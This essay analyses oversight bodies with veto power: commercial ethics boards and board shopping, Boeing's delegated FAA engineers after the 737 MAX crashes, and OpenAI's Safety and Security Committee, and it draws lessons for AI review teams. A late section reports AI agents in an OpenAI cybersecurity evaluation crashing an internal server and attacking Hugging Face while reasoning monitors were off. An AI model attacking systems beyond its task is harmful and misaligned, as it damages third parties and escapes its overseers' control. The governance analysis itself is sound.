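This board was Coast IRB, a company in Colorado. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a March 2009 hearing, the plan was to pour a full litre of the product into a woman's abdomen. The investigators had based the product on a real one that the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections. Coast's members voted for the plan 7 to 0. The doctor who reviewed it wondered whether the FDA had really cleared the product, but told the others that the answer would not affect his recommendation.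 The chair voted yes without reading the full plan. When Congress asked for Coast's records five months later, Coast's staff worked out within a few hours that the study was a sham.

Coast's chief executive attacked the investigators in his written testimony, but the company admitted it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions", according to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*. Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* reports that the FDA sent Coast a warning letter on 14 April 2009, and that the company agreed to accept no new studies and allow no new subjects into existing ones. Coast later closed.

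One approval out of three is weak evidence of how common such boards are. The investigators picked boards with light paperwork and did not try any university boards, many of which had approved badly flawed studies in Goldman and Katz's experiment. Data presented at the hearing showed that Coast had rejected one of 356 proposals in five years, but the teaching hospital in Chlebowski's study rejected none of 168. It took a fake proposal to expose Coast, because its rejection rate would not have set it apart. The two careful boards did not question the forged licence, so they too relied on applicants to be honest about who they were.

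The investigators also set up a fake board, with a three-legged dog called Trooper as its president, and advertised "Fast Approval!" The health department registered the board through an online form because it did not check whether the information on such forms was true. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and related applications a month. A real company then asked the fake board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The company's research coordinator cited the board's low price and quick turnaround as the reasons.

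### The market for review

Ethics boards used to belong mostly to the universities and hospitals where research took place. In 1981 the FDA extended its review requirement to studies outside such institutions, for example by doctors in private practice, and independent boards multiplied partly to review these studies. GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by disrupting research at universities, but the FDA later also estimated that independent boards review about half of the research it regulates.

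Two companies, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of the independent boards' reviews in 2021. Those reviews covered roughly 44% of the drug research in GAO's data, slightly more than the country's university boards covered together. Both companies grew by buying competitors with private equity money.

Federal policy has also helped independent boards, which have more experience of reviewing for many sites at once. The FDA recommended in 2006 that trials with several sites use a single board, and a 2020 rule required this of federally funded studies. Relying on one board also makes the choice of board more important.

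### Paying the reviewer

A drug company typically chooses and pays the independent board that reviews its trial. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the decision, a board that refuses a study may lose the company's next one to a competitor, so a false alarm can lose it business. If the board misses a hazard, the harm falls mainly on the volunteers, and people may never trace it back to the review. A board that competes on speed also has a reason not to ask a question that would take a month to answer.

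Ownership can add to the conflict. *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research* (The New York Times, October 2025) examined WCG's work for Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Novo used WCG to review 17 trials between 2012 and late 2019, when Novo's parent company bought a stake in WCG. It has used WCG for at least 46 since, or about three times as many a year. Some of the rise may reflect Novo running more trials as it looked for new uses for its best-selling ingredient. The reviews are confidential, so the reporters could not tell whether WCG had been lenient.

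WCG also earns more from helping companies run trials than from reviewing them. In a 2021 filing, it denied having a conflict of interest but warned investors that regulators might think doing both compromised its decisions.

The evidence of pressure to work fast is more direct. Three former Advarra employees told The New York Times that they had quotas for processing consent forms, and one said workers who missed their quota got a warning. Advarra denies imposing quotas or paying bonuses for speed. A former medical executive at Western, the board that became part of WCG, said its new owners laid off 30% of the workforce in 2012 and replaced outside board members with employees. He believed such savings led to less rigorous reviews.

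Advarra approved a drug trial that planned not to tell 274 volunteers that their genes made brain injuries more likely. Two high-risk volunteers died. This is the worst outcome in the article, but it is hard to blame on payment because ethics boards outside the United States had approved the same plan.

Speed is a good argument for independent boards. Two of them told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, compared with about 18 weeks at two boards that belonged to research institutions. Members of independent boards are often paid and may meet several times a week, while university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. Some institutions send later-stage drug trials to independent boards and review their own researchers' studies themselves, which lets each board specialise.

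Independent ethics boards can also argue that they are separate from the university that wants the grant. A university gains money and prestige when its researchers' studies go ahead, and it may hold a stake in the product. Members of its ethics board can have conflicts too. In a 2015 survey by Eric Campbell and colleagues, which GAO cites, a quarter of the academic board members who reported conflicts of interest had voted on studies affected by those conflicts.

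Independent boards try to keep business interests out of their reviews. Five of the six that GAO questioned barred business staff from serving on the board, and some barred members from owning shares in the company. These precautions are sensible, but some experts told GAO that there is no evidence that they lead to more ethical decisions. Only two of the six independent boards routinely visited research sites after approving a study, compared with four of the five boards at research institutions.

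Payment gives independent boards a motive to be lenient, and there are credible complaints that they rush reviews, but this evidence does not show that they approve more dangerous studies than university boards do. A fairer test would be to send the same flawed proposals to many boards of both kinds.

An AI company that hires outside safety assessors can choose and pay them, as a drug company can with its reviewers. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a common fund that would end the direct payment, but a company that could still pick its assessor would keep much of the same influence.

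### Few inspections

The government could offset these pressures by inspecting boards often, but it inspects few of the roughly 2,300 it oversees. OHRP aims for three to four routine inspections a year, but GAO found that OHRP completed 29 in the twelve years to 2021. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year over the same period, including those prompted by complaints. At that rate, the agency would inspect each organisation under its authority about once every eight years.

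OHRP's authority over independent boards was unclear until 2018, so it made no routine inspections of them before then. It completed the first in 2022 and found violations. The FDA put 7% of its inspections of independent boards in its most serious category, compared with 4% for all boards. This is weak evidence that independent boards are worse, because the FDA does not choose boards at random and many violations it cites concern paperwork.

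By the end of 2025 the FDA had changed its plans for inspecting boards. It calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it could manage. It also found that fewer than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection were independent, although independent boards reviewed about half the research. According to GAO, the FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, with no fixed timetable for the rest. OHRP is still developing a new way to choose which boards to inspect, and says staff cuts are slowing the work.

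GAO has also closed its recommendation on measuring whether boards protect people. It was satisfied that the two agencies had consulted widely enough, but the agencies did not adopt any new measure.

### Asking a second board

Veto avoidance can be as simple as trying again elsewhere, which critics call board shopping. Because boards often disagree, it can work even if every board is honest. Suppose each board would approve a certain bad study with probability q, and the boards decide independently. A sponsor who tries n boards then gets at least one approval with probability

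1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each board has a 10% chance of approving a flawed study, and the boards decide independently, a sponsor willing to try five boards has a 41% chance of getting approval. The true chance would probably be lower, because a flaw that leads one board to reject a study is likely to lead others to reject it too, and because applications take time. But letting applicants choose their board can still make a veto that works nine times in ten much weaker.

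In 1998 the health department's inspector general reported hearing of "a few situations" in which sponsors or researchers had switched boards after an unwelcome review, without telling the new board. She worried that the new board would not know what had concerned the first, and she recommended requiring applicants to disclose earlier reviews. She did not object to second opinions themselves.

In 2002 the FDA asked for comments on a rule that would require applicants to tell an ethics board about earlier reviews, and it raised several difficulties. An unfavourable review could be a refusal or only a request for major changes, so the rule would have to define which outcomes applicants must disclose. A second board might defer to a well-known university's decision even if that decision was poor. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because the agency might never learn of the first review.

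The FDA received 55 comments on its proposal. Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of board shopping and did not consider it a significant problem. Many worried that the proposal would cause extra work and delay. OHRP also saw no reason to think that shopping was common in research the health department supported. The FDA dropped the proposal in January 2006, concluding that shopping either did not happen or was too minor to justify a rule.

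This conclusion rests on weak evidence. A board that does not know about an earlier refusal cannot report it, and sponsors who have shopped around have little reason to say so. GAO's test three years later showed that a real company could have used Coast's approval despite the other boards' objections. When the investigators contacted the board that had called the plan junk, someone there asked whether another board had approved it.

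A research manager in an AI company could seek easier approval by moving a project to a group with a more lenient review team. The company could prevent this more easily than the FDA could, by keeping one record of refusals that every review team must check.

### Research that no board reviews

Researchers may also describe a project in a way that takes it outside a board's authority. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that only wants to improve its own care can call the work quality improvement and go ahead without board review. Other projects, such as many anonymous surveys, count as research but are exempt from review, and the latest revision of the rule added exemptions. OHRP recommends that someone other than the researcher, who knows the regulations well, decide whether a study is exempt.

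People can disagree in good faith about whether a project counts as research. In the 2000s, a project led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University had intensive care units in Michigan use a checklist to prevent infections from catheters. The university's ethics board treated the project as exempt. In 2007, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) decided that it was research that had needed review, and data collection stopped. The checklist posed little risk, and infections had fallen sharply. After public criticism, OHRP allowed the work to continue in 2008. A strict definition of research can delay work that protects patients, though loosening it lets risky work escape review.

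Privately funded research can escape the federal rules if it does not involve a product that the FDA regulates. The best-known example is Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. For a week in January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that some users saw from their friends. The experiment covered 689,003 people, and the company did not ask them for specific consent. Users who saw fewer posts of one kind then used slightly fewer words of that kind themselves.

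Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell University researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Cornell's board had decided it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and collected the data, and the Cornell researchers had access only to the results. Yet the paper credits all three with designing the research. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

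There is no sign that the researchers divided the work this way to avoid the board, and Facebook often ran experiments on what its users saw. But because of the division, no ethics board had to approve an experiment on more than half a million people. A veto over AI research would have the same gap if it covered only experiments that a research team ran itself. The team could help design an experiment, leave another department or a contractor to run it, and then analyse the results.

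## Boeing engineers who approve designs on the regulator's behalf

Boeing employees make many of the safety decisions that American law assigns to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing pays them and they work beside the people who design and build its aircraft, but they can refuse to approve a design, a test or a finished plane. Few working arrangements are closer to a paired review team. Boeing already had this system when it developed the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

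### How the delegation works

Congress has allowed aviation officials to delegate this kind of work since the 1920s. The FAA introduced the present system, organisation designation authorisation, in 2009, partly to ease its own workload, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's audit *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Under this system, the FAA authorises a company, and a unit of the company's employees acts for the agency. Boeing's unit had more than 1,000 members when a congressionally ordered expert panel examined it for the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024).

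The unit's engineers approve designs and witness tests, and its inspectors check that parts and planes match the approved design. The unit cannot approve a whole new model by itself. The law firm Adams and Reese explains that the FAA reviews the unit's evidence and, only if it agrees, issues a type certificate approving the design. But the FAA may let the unit issue the airworthiness certificate that each aircraft needs before Boeing can deliver it.

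Boeing chooses the members, but since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new one who works on design, under a law set out in GovInfo's *Title 49—Transportation § 44741*. The agency must decide within 30 days and can withdraw its approval at any time. Members remain Boeing employees, but they answer to the FAA when they approve something, and the company must not give them other duties that conflict with that work.

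The FAA supervises the unit by approving its manual of procedures, inspecting its work and auditing it at least once every seven years. GovInfo's *Title 49—Transportation § 44736* also requires the agency to assign its own specialists to advise and monitor the members who judge whether a large aircraft complies with the rules. Neither Boeing nor the FAA may forbid a member to talk to FAA staff.

No Boeing manager can legally overrule a member who refuses to approve something, but there are two ways around a refusal, and both have been used. A manager can look for another member who will approve it, or Boeing can take the dispute to the FAA, whose managers may decide in the company's favour.

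### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor. False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not recover either aircraft.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." While Boeing was developing the MAX, the head of its unit that approved designs for the FAA was also the vice-president in charge of safety, security and compliance for commercial aircraft. According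 to Business Jet Traveler, the committee documented several cases in which employees acting for the FAA did not pass on information that could have made the MAX safer. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the committee also found that FAA management had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing," which it called regulatory capture. A reviewer who can appeal to a regulator gains little if the regulator's managers want to please the company.

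In a 2021 report, DOT OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the unit's structure did not ensure its members were independent enough. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. More independence might not have been enough, because the FAA lacked information as well as resolve.

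### What members told the FAA

The FAA investigated the unit again between May and July 2021, more than two years after the second crash. CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern* quotes a member who had to "have a sit down with a manager" to explain a refusal. The member indicated that the company had then looked for someone else in the unit who would approve, much as a drug company can try a second ethics board. Another member said managers were dismayed when engineers found fault with a design, because it could delay deliveries.

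American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight* reports that 35% of the people the FAA surveyed raised concerns or described experiences suggesting that their environment did not support independence. Ian Won, the acting manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing, wrote that the company's structure provided "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

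The 35% figure is the FAA's interpretation of what people told it, and some may have described old or mild incidents. Boeing then agreed to an anonymous survey of all 1,400 people in the unit, according to World of Aviation, so the first survey presumably reached fewer of them. The other 65% is not reassuring, because if managers can choose whom to ask, they need only one member who finds it hard to refuse.

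Boeing said it took the findings seriously and was working to improve the unit's independence. It had also agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases, HSToday reports. In both cases, the FAA alleged that Boeing had put undue pressure on the unit's members or interfered with them. In one, it also alleged that Boeing had structured the unit improperly.

### The ban on interference

In 2020, after the crashes, Congress made it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and a supervisor who does so can be fined personally. The same act removed a 2018 instruction that the FAA should "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's manual unless it found a safety reason not to.

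The ban defines interference narrowly. It covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would think were intended as improper influence, and other duties that conflict with the member's work for the FAA (Justia, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, 2020). A manager who shouts at a member would probably break the law, but one who waits six months and gives the member a slightly worse performance review might not, even though the review could do more to discourage the next refusal.

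The engineers' union SPEEA (2024) described a dispute that year involving an engineer in Boeing's system who had complained of retaliation and interference. Boeing filed the required report with the FAA, but told the engineer that the complaint met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the definition of retaliation, and closed the case. It refused to show the union what it had sent the agency. The union was still appealing the engineer's negative performance review. This is the union's account of an unresolved dispute, and Boeing may have been right about the law.

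The law also requires members to report interference first to a company office, which investigates and then sends its findings to the FAA. Boeing initially took almost six months, on average, to tell the FAA about a case. After revising its manual in June 2023, it did so within seven days but still left out details the FAA needed to judge the investigation.

The FAA was even slower. DOT OIG reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported and found that the FAA had closed 14 of them, after 335 days on average. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. In September 2023 the FAA added another layer of review to make its decisions more consistent, which extended its timetable from 30 days to 75. A ruling a year later offers little protection to an engineer who has to keep working with the same managers after refusing to sign.

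### New supervisors on paper

In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business divisions, and placed it under a new chief aerospace safety officer. A year later Boeing appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral person members can go to with problems at work. The expert panel reviewed the results in 2023. Its members included FAA and NASA staff, airline employees, union representatives and people from other manufacturers. They drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

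The panel thought the new structure was better because it left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through furlough rankings, which help decide whom the company lays off in a downturn. Members also described changes in how their leaders treated them, and assignments they had not asked for. All of these make it personally riskier for an engineer to refuse approval, even if no one overrules the refusal.

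Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. The supervisor who controlled each engineer's pay and career took part in the company's annual audit of how well that engineer performed the FAA's work. The panel asked for measurements showing whether the reforms had worked, but Boeing did not provide any.

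Employees were often unsure where to take a safety concern. Many doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their manager. But a manager could end up investigating a complaint from within their own reporting line. Some employees hesitated to report concerns for fear of retaliation.

The protections had also made some employees reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated argument over whether a design met the rules could look like interference. A paired review team depends on such arguments. FAA staff made the problem worse by asking members about matters outside their official role, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers. Colleagues have less reason to confide in a reviewer whom the regulator also uses as a general source of information.

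Interviews cannot show how many engineers had suffered retaliation, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. But the law that created the panel required at least 18 members to support each recommendation, so a few hostile critics are unlikely to have shaped the result. In September 2024 the agency accepted all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

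Boeing had also begun to factor product safety into its executives' annual bonuses. In 2022, safety made up about 4% of the award.

### The FAA takes back the final inspection

The FAA's strongest remedy was to issue some airworthiness certificates itself. It stopped letting Boeing's unit issue them for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022.

FAA managers said members were most likely to face undue pressure at this final inspection, because it is the last step before delivery. Boeing could previously present a plane to its own unit at any time, which could leave members too little time to inspect it properly before the delivery date. The FAA made Boeing schedule inspections in advance, which removed much of the pressure. A company could make this change without a regulator's help.

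The agency was less careful about when to hand the work back. In August 2023 FAA officials began the process of returning it to Boeing. The official who drafted the request had seen steady improvement in the aircraft, but DOT OIG analysed that official's own data on the 737 and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, a total rise of nearly three. Inspectors may have become better at finding problems, but the data did not show that there were fewer. The managers behind the request also did not know that another FAA group had open investigations into undue pressure.

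In January 2024, before senior officials had decided whether to return the suspended authority, a door plug panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened and closed the panel during a repair, and a photograph showed it back in place without bolts in three visible locations. The FAA told the inspector general that it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce them, and then agreed to write specific, measurable ones. As with restart authority, an organisation that suspends someone's power should decide in advance what would justify restoring it.

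The FAA announced in September 2025 that Boeing could again issue some of these certificates, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. If both keep good records, the arrangement should allow a direct comparison of how many problems each finds. By June 2026 only two of the 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 report were still open, and neither concerned the unit's independence. The inspector general had accepted the FAA's response to the other 12, but that doesn't show that the pressure had stopped.

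### Why the FAA delegates at all

The door plug accident is also an argument for delegation. Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023, almost four years after the FAA took over issuing the certificates, so the agency itself must have certified it. An inspector who arrives at the end cannot easily see whether a bolt is missing behind a panel.

The FAA could not inspect all of Boeing's production. Final assembly involves more than 2,400 processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787. The agency carried out over 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, far more than its own rules required, but it rarely inspected anything outside the first shift from Monday to Friday. Its inspectors also tended to choose processes they already knew. Replacing the Boeing unit that approves designs on the FAA's behalf, which has more than 1,000 people, would require the government to hire many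 more specialists. A panel found that both Boeing and the FAA were struggling to keep experienced staff in this field.

Reviewers inside a company can also miss problems. Boeing's quality system requires a manufacturer to inspect the first part it produces, to prove that its process works. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had passed this inspection, and neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed that the other six had not. The section that passed was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. The case for embedded reviewers rests on what they can see from inside, but someone still has to tell them to check.

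### What a regulator adds

Much of the Boeing members' power comes from outside the company. Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without a certificate, so it cannot abolish the veto when a refusal becomes expensive. An AI company that creates a review team by its own policy can change that policy. It could forbid managers to pressure reviewers, but it would have to enforce the rule against the people responsible for its next product. It also could not transfer the work to inspectors employed outside the company, as the FAA did in 2019, unless it had arranged for an outside body with the staff and knowledge to take over.

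The right to talk to the regulator is also hard to copy. A Boeing engineer can call the FAA without asking anyone, but an AI reviewer who contacted an outside assessor might break a confidentiality agreement unless the company had given permission in advance.

Other lessons apply with or without a regulator. Ending research managers' control over reviewers' pay is not enough if those managers still influence performance ratings and layoffs, or if the new reporting lines exist only on the organisation chart. Teams should have to book reviews in advance, and complaints of pressure need an answer within days.

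A regulator can also weaken a reviewer. FAA staff told the panel that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the Boeing engineer who had refused approval and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before settling such disputes, but it did not ask them to consult the engineer.

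## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A committee of directors at OpenAI can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk rules would allow it. No AI developer has disclosed a stronger formal power to stop its own work. Like Boeing's unit, the committee has government support, because OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 that the committee would keep its powers. But its members are part-time directors who learn about models largely from the company's managers, whereas Boeing's engineers work beside the people they review.

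### The board before the committee

OpenAI had an earlier review body, the Deployment Safety Board, usually described as a joint board with its partner and investor Microsoft. The board's work came up in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused chief executive Sam Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board reviewed it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful."

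If Campbell is right, Microsoft did not need to override anyone. The model was in use before the reviewers had reached a conclusion.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also claimed that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reports. Musk lost because he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict does not show whether Molo's claim is true.

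The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent faced a bigger test of its authority in 2023, when it fired Altman and he got his job back within days. That episode is a good reason not to judge OpenAI's directors by their formal powers alone.

### From advice to approval

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior staff, among them the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee therefore included several of the people whose work it was supposed to examine.

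After a 90-day review, the committee recommended independent oversight, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left the committee. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it could delay a release until the company addressed the committee's concerns. However, it would oversee releases "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether it could hold back a model that the other directors wanted to release.

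The committee's position became stronger when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation would also appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before they agreed not to object.

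OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) places the committee in the nonprofit rather than the company. A contract between the two must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. The chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are very similar.

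On safety and security, the company's directors and the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier calculation, an organisation should stop work when the chance of harm exceeds D/H, where D is the loss from stopping and H is the harm averted. The agreement in effect removes investors' losses from D. If D is 1, H is 100 and four-fifths of D is lost profit, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.2%. Some of D remains because a delay may also keep a useful model from the public.

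The nonprofit is a large stockholder, and it will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, raises the concern in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this could bias the committee towards speed. Read literally, the California agreement also forbids members to consider the nonprofit's gains as a stockholder. But a director could sincerely believe that a richer foundation serves the mission better, and nobody outside the committee would know whether that belief had affected a decision.

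### Releases, training runs and tests

The California agreement is less clear about work before a release. It gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and the approval right covers company actions in that area, which seems to include training runs and internal tests. But the strongest measure the agreement mentions is halting a release, and the approval right must be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring. By then, the only power to stop work that OpenAI had announced was the power to delay a release. A company lawyer could reasonably argue that the committee may approve the general rules for training but not stop a particular run.

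Two unpublished documents could settle the question: the contract between the nonprofit and the company, and a written decision by the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, that sets out the committee's authority. In a second report, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to release the decision and the relevant wording of the contract.

In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter describes the committee's power modestly, saying it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." He thought the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. When O'Brien asked whether it had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

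### Who could overrule the committee

If the contract matches the agreement, no manager at the company may release a model that the committee has halted. The nonprofit's full board may be able to overrule the committee. The committee is part of that board and gets its authority from it, and none of the published terms makes the committee's decisions final against the board. Altman sits on the nonprofit's board, and in early September 2026 all of its ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreement names Kolter as the committee's chair at the time of the restructuring but does not guarantee that he will stay.

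Kolter has some protection from investors. The company's other shareholders can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, but Kolter is not a director of the company. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards, so investors could remove them from the company's board but not from the nonprofit's.

The attorneys general are a further safeguard. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. OpenAI, like Boeing, therefore cannot simply abolish the veto when it becomes expensive. But the FAA assigns its own specialists to monitor Boeing's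 engineers, while the attorneys general rely on periodic meetings and on what OpenAI tells them.

### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff, is closer to model development than the committee is. Its duties come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, which the company last updated in April 2025. The group considers how a model could cause severe harm, whether it has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

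OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have a binding veto. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI could therefore release a model over the group's objections unless the committee learned of them and stepped in. This arrangement may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

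The group has little legal backing. A California statute allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI published its narrower Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework leaves out the group's responsibilities, so managers who ignored the group would probably not be breaking any rule the state can enforce.

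Both the group and the committee also need people to test the models. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Two formal delays

In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* and answered the question he had declined to answer six months earlier. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that many other times its questions or requests for more data before the final review had ended up delaying a model. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony from the 12 May trial transcript, and Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

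The sworn testimony that the committee has delayed models weakens one of the harshest criticisms of the restructuring. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

Even so, the two delays are hard to interpret, because the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or how many releases it considered. Outsiders therefore can't compare its record with the refusal rates of ethics boards. The pattern looks similar, since those boards also rarely refuse a study but often delay one with questions.

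The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked them for anything very difficult. Managers can easily agree to wait a week for a missing test result. They would find it much harder to accept a three-month delay while a rival released its own model, and there is no public record of such a delay.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face attack

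The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during internal testing, where the committee's power is least clear. Not For Private Gain describes the main decisions, drawing on an account OpenAI published that August. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required." On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents later attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible.

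OpenAI thus decided first to let the evaluation continue and then to restart work after a failure. Neither decision concerned a release, so if the committee's approval right covers only releases, it had no formal say in either. If the right also covers testing, someone still had to tell the committee what was happening, and what it knew at the time is not public. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

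The restart came ten days after the advice of 27 June. Even part-time directors can arrange a call in ten days, so the committee could have decided whether to restart if a rule had required staff to ask it. OpenAI could have required evaluations to stay stopped after an unexplained security failure until someone outside the evaluation team agreed to resume them. The offshore drilling rule similarly takes the restart decision away from a task's immediate supervisor.

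A referral might not have changed the outcome, because the directors would have relied on the same staff, who did not yet understand the problem. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its tools for monitoring models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, but that is easier to say in hindsight. On 27 June the staff had a suspicious pattern to explain, and many such patterns turn out to be harmless.

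Pausing an evaluation is usually much less disruptive than pausing a large training run, so a fairly small chance of harm should have been enough to justify it. People at OpenAI may not have seen a pause as a minor disruption, given the pressure from executives to keep tests moving. OpenAI has since built its Control Room system, which would make such a pause very fast once somebody decided on it.

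### Part-time directors and other people's staff

Before the attack, several critics had questioned whether the committee could do its job. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help the nonprofit oversee the company. The foundation had hired staff, but for grantmaking and general operations. Musk's lawyer complained in his closing argument that the foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

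OpenAI can answer that the committee does not need to repeat the company's tests. About 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, as Lopatto and Field reported during Kolter's testimony, and the committee regularly meets representatives of the safety teams. This division of labour is sensible as long as bad news reaches the directors, but the safety staff work for the company whose decisions the committee reviews. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing's safety assessments of the 737 MAX.

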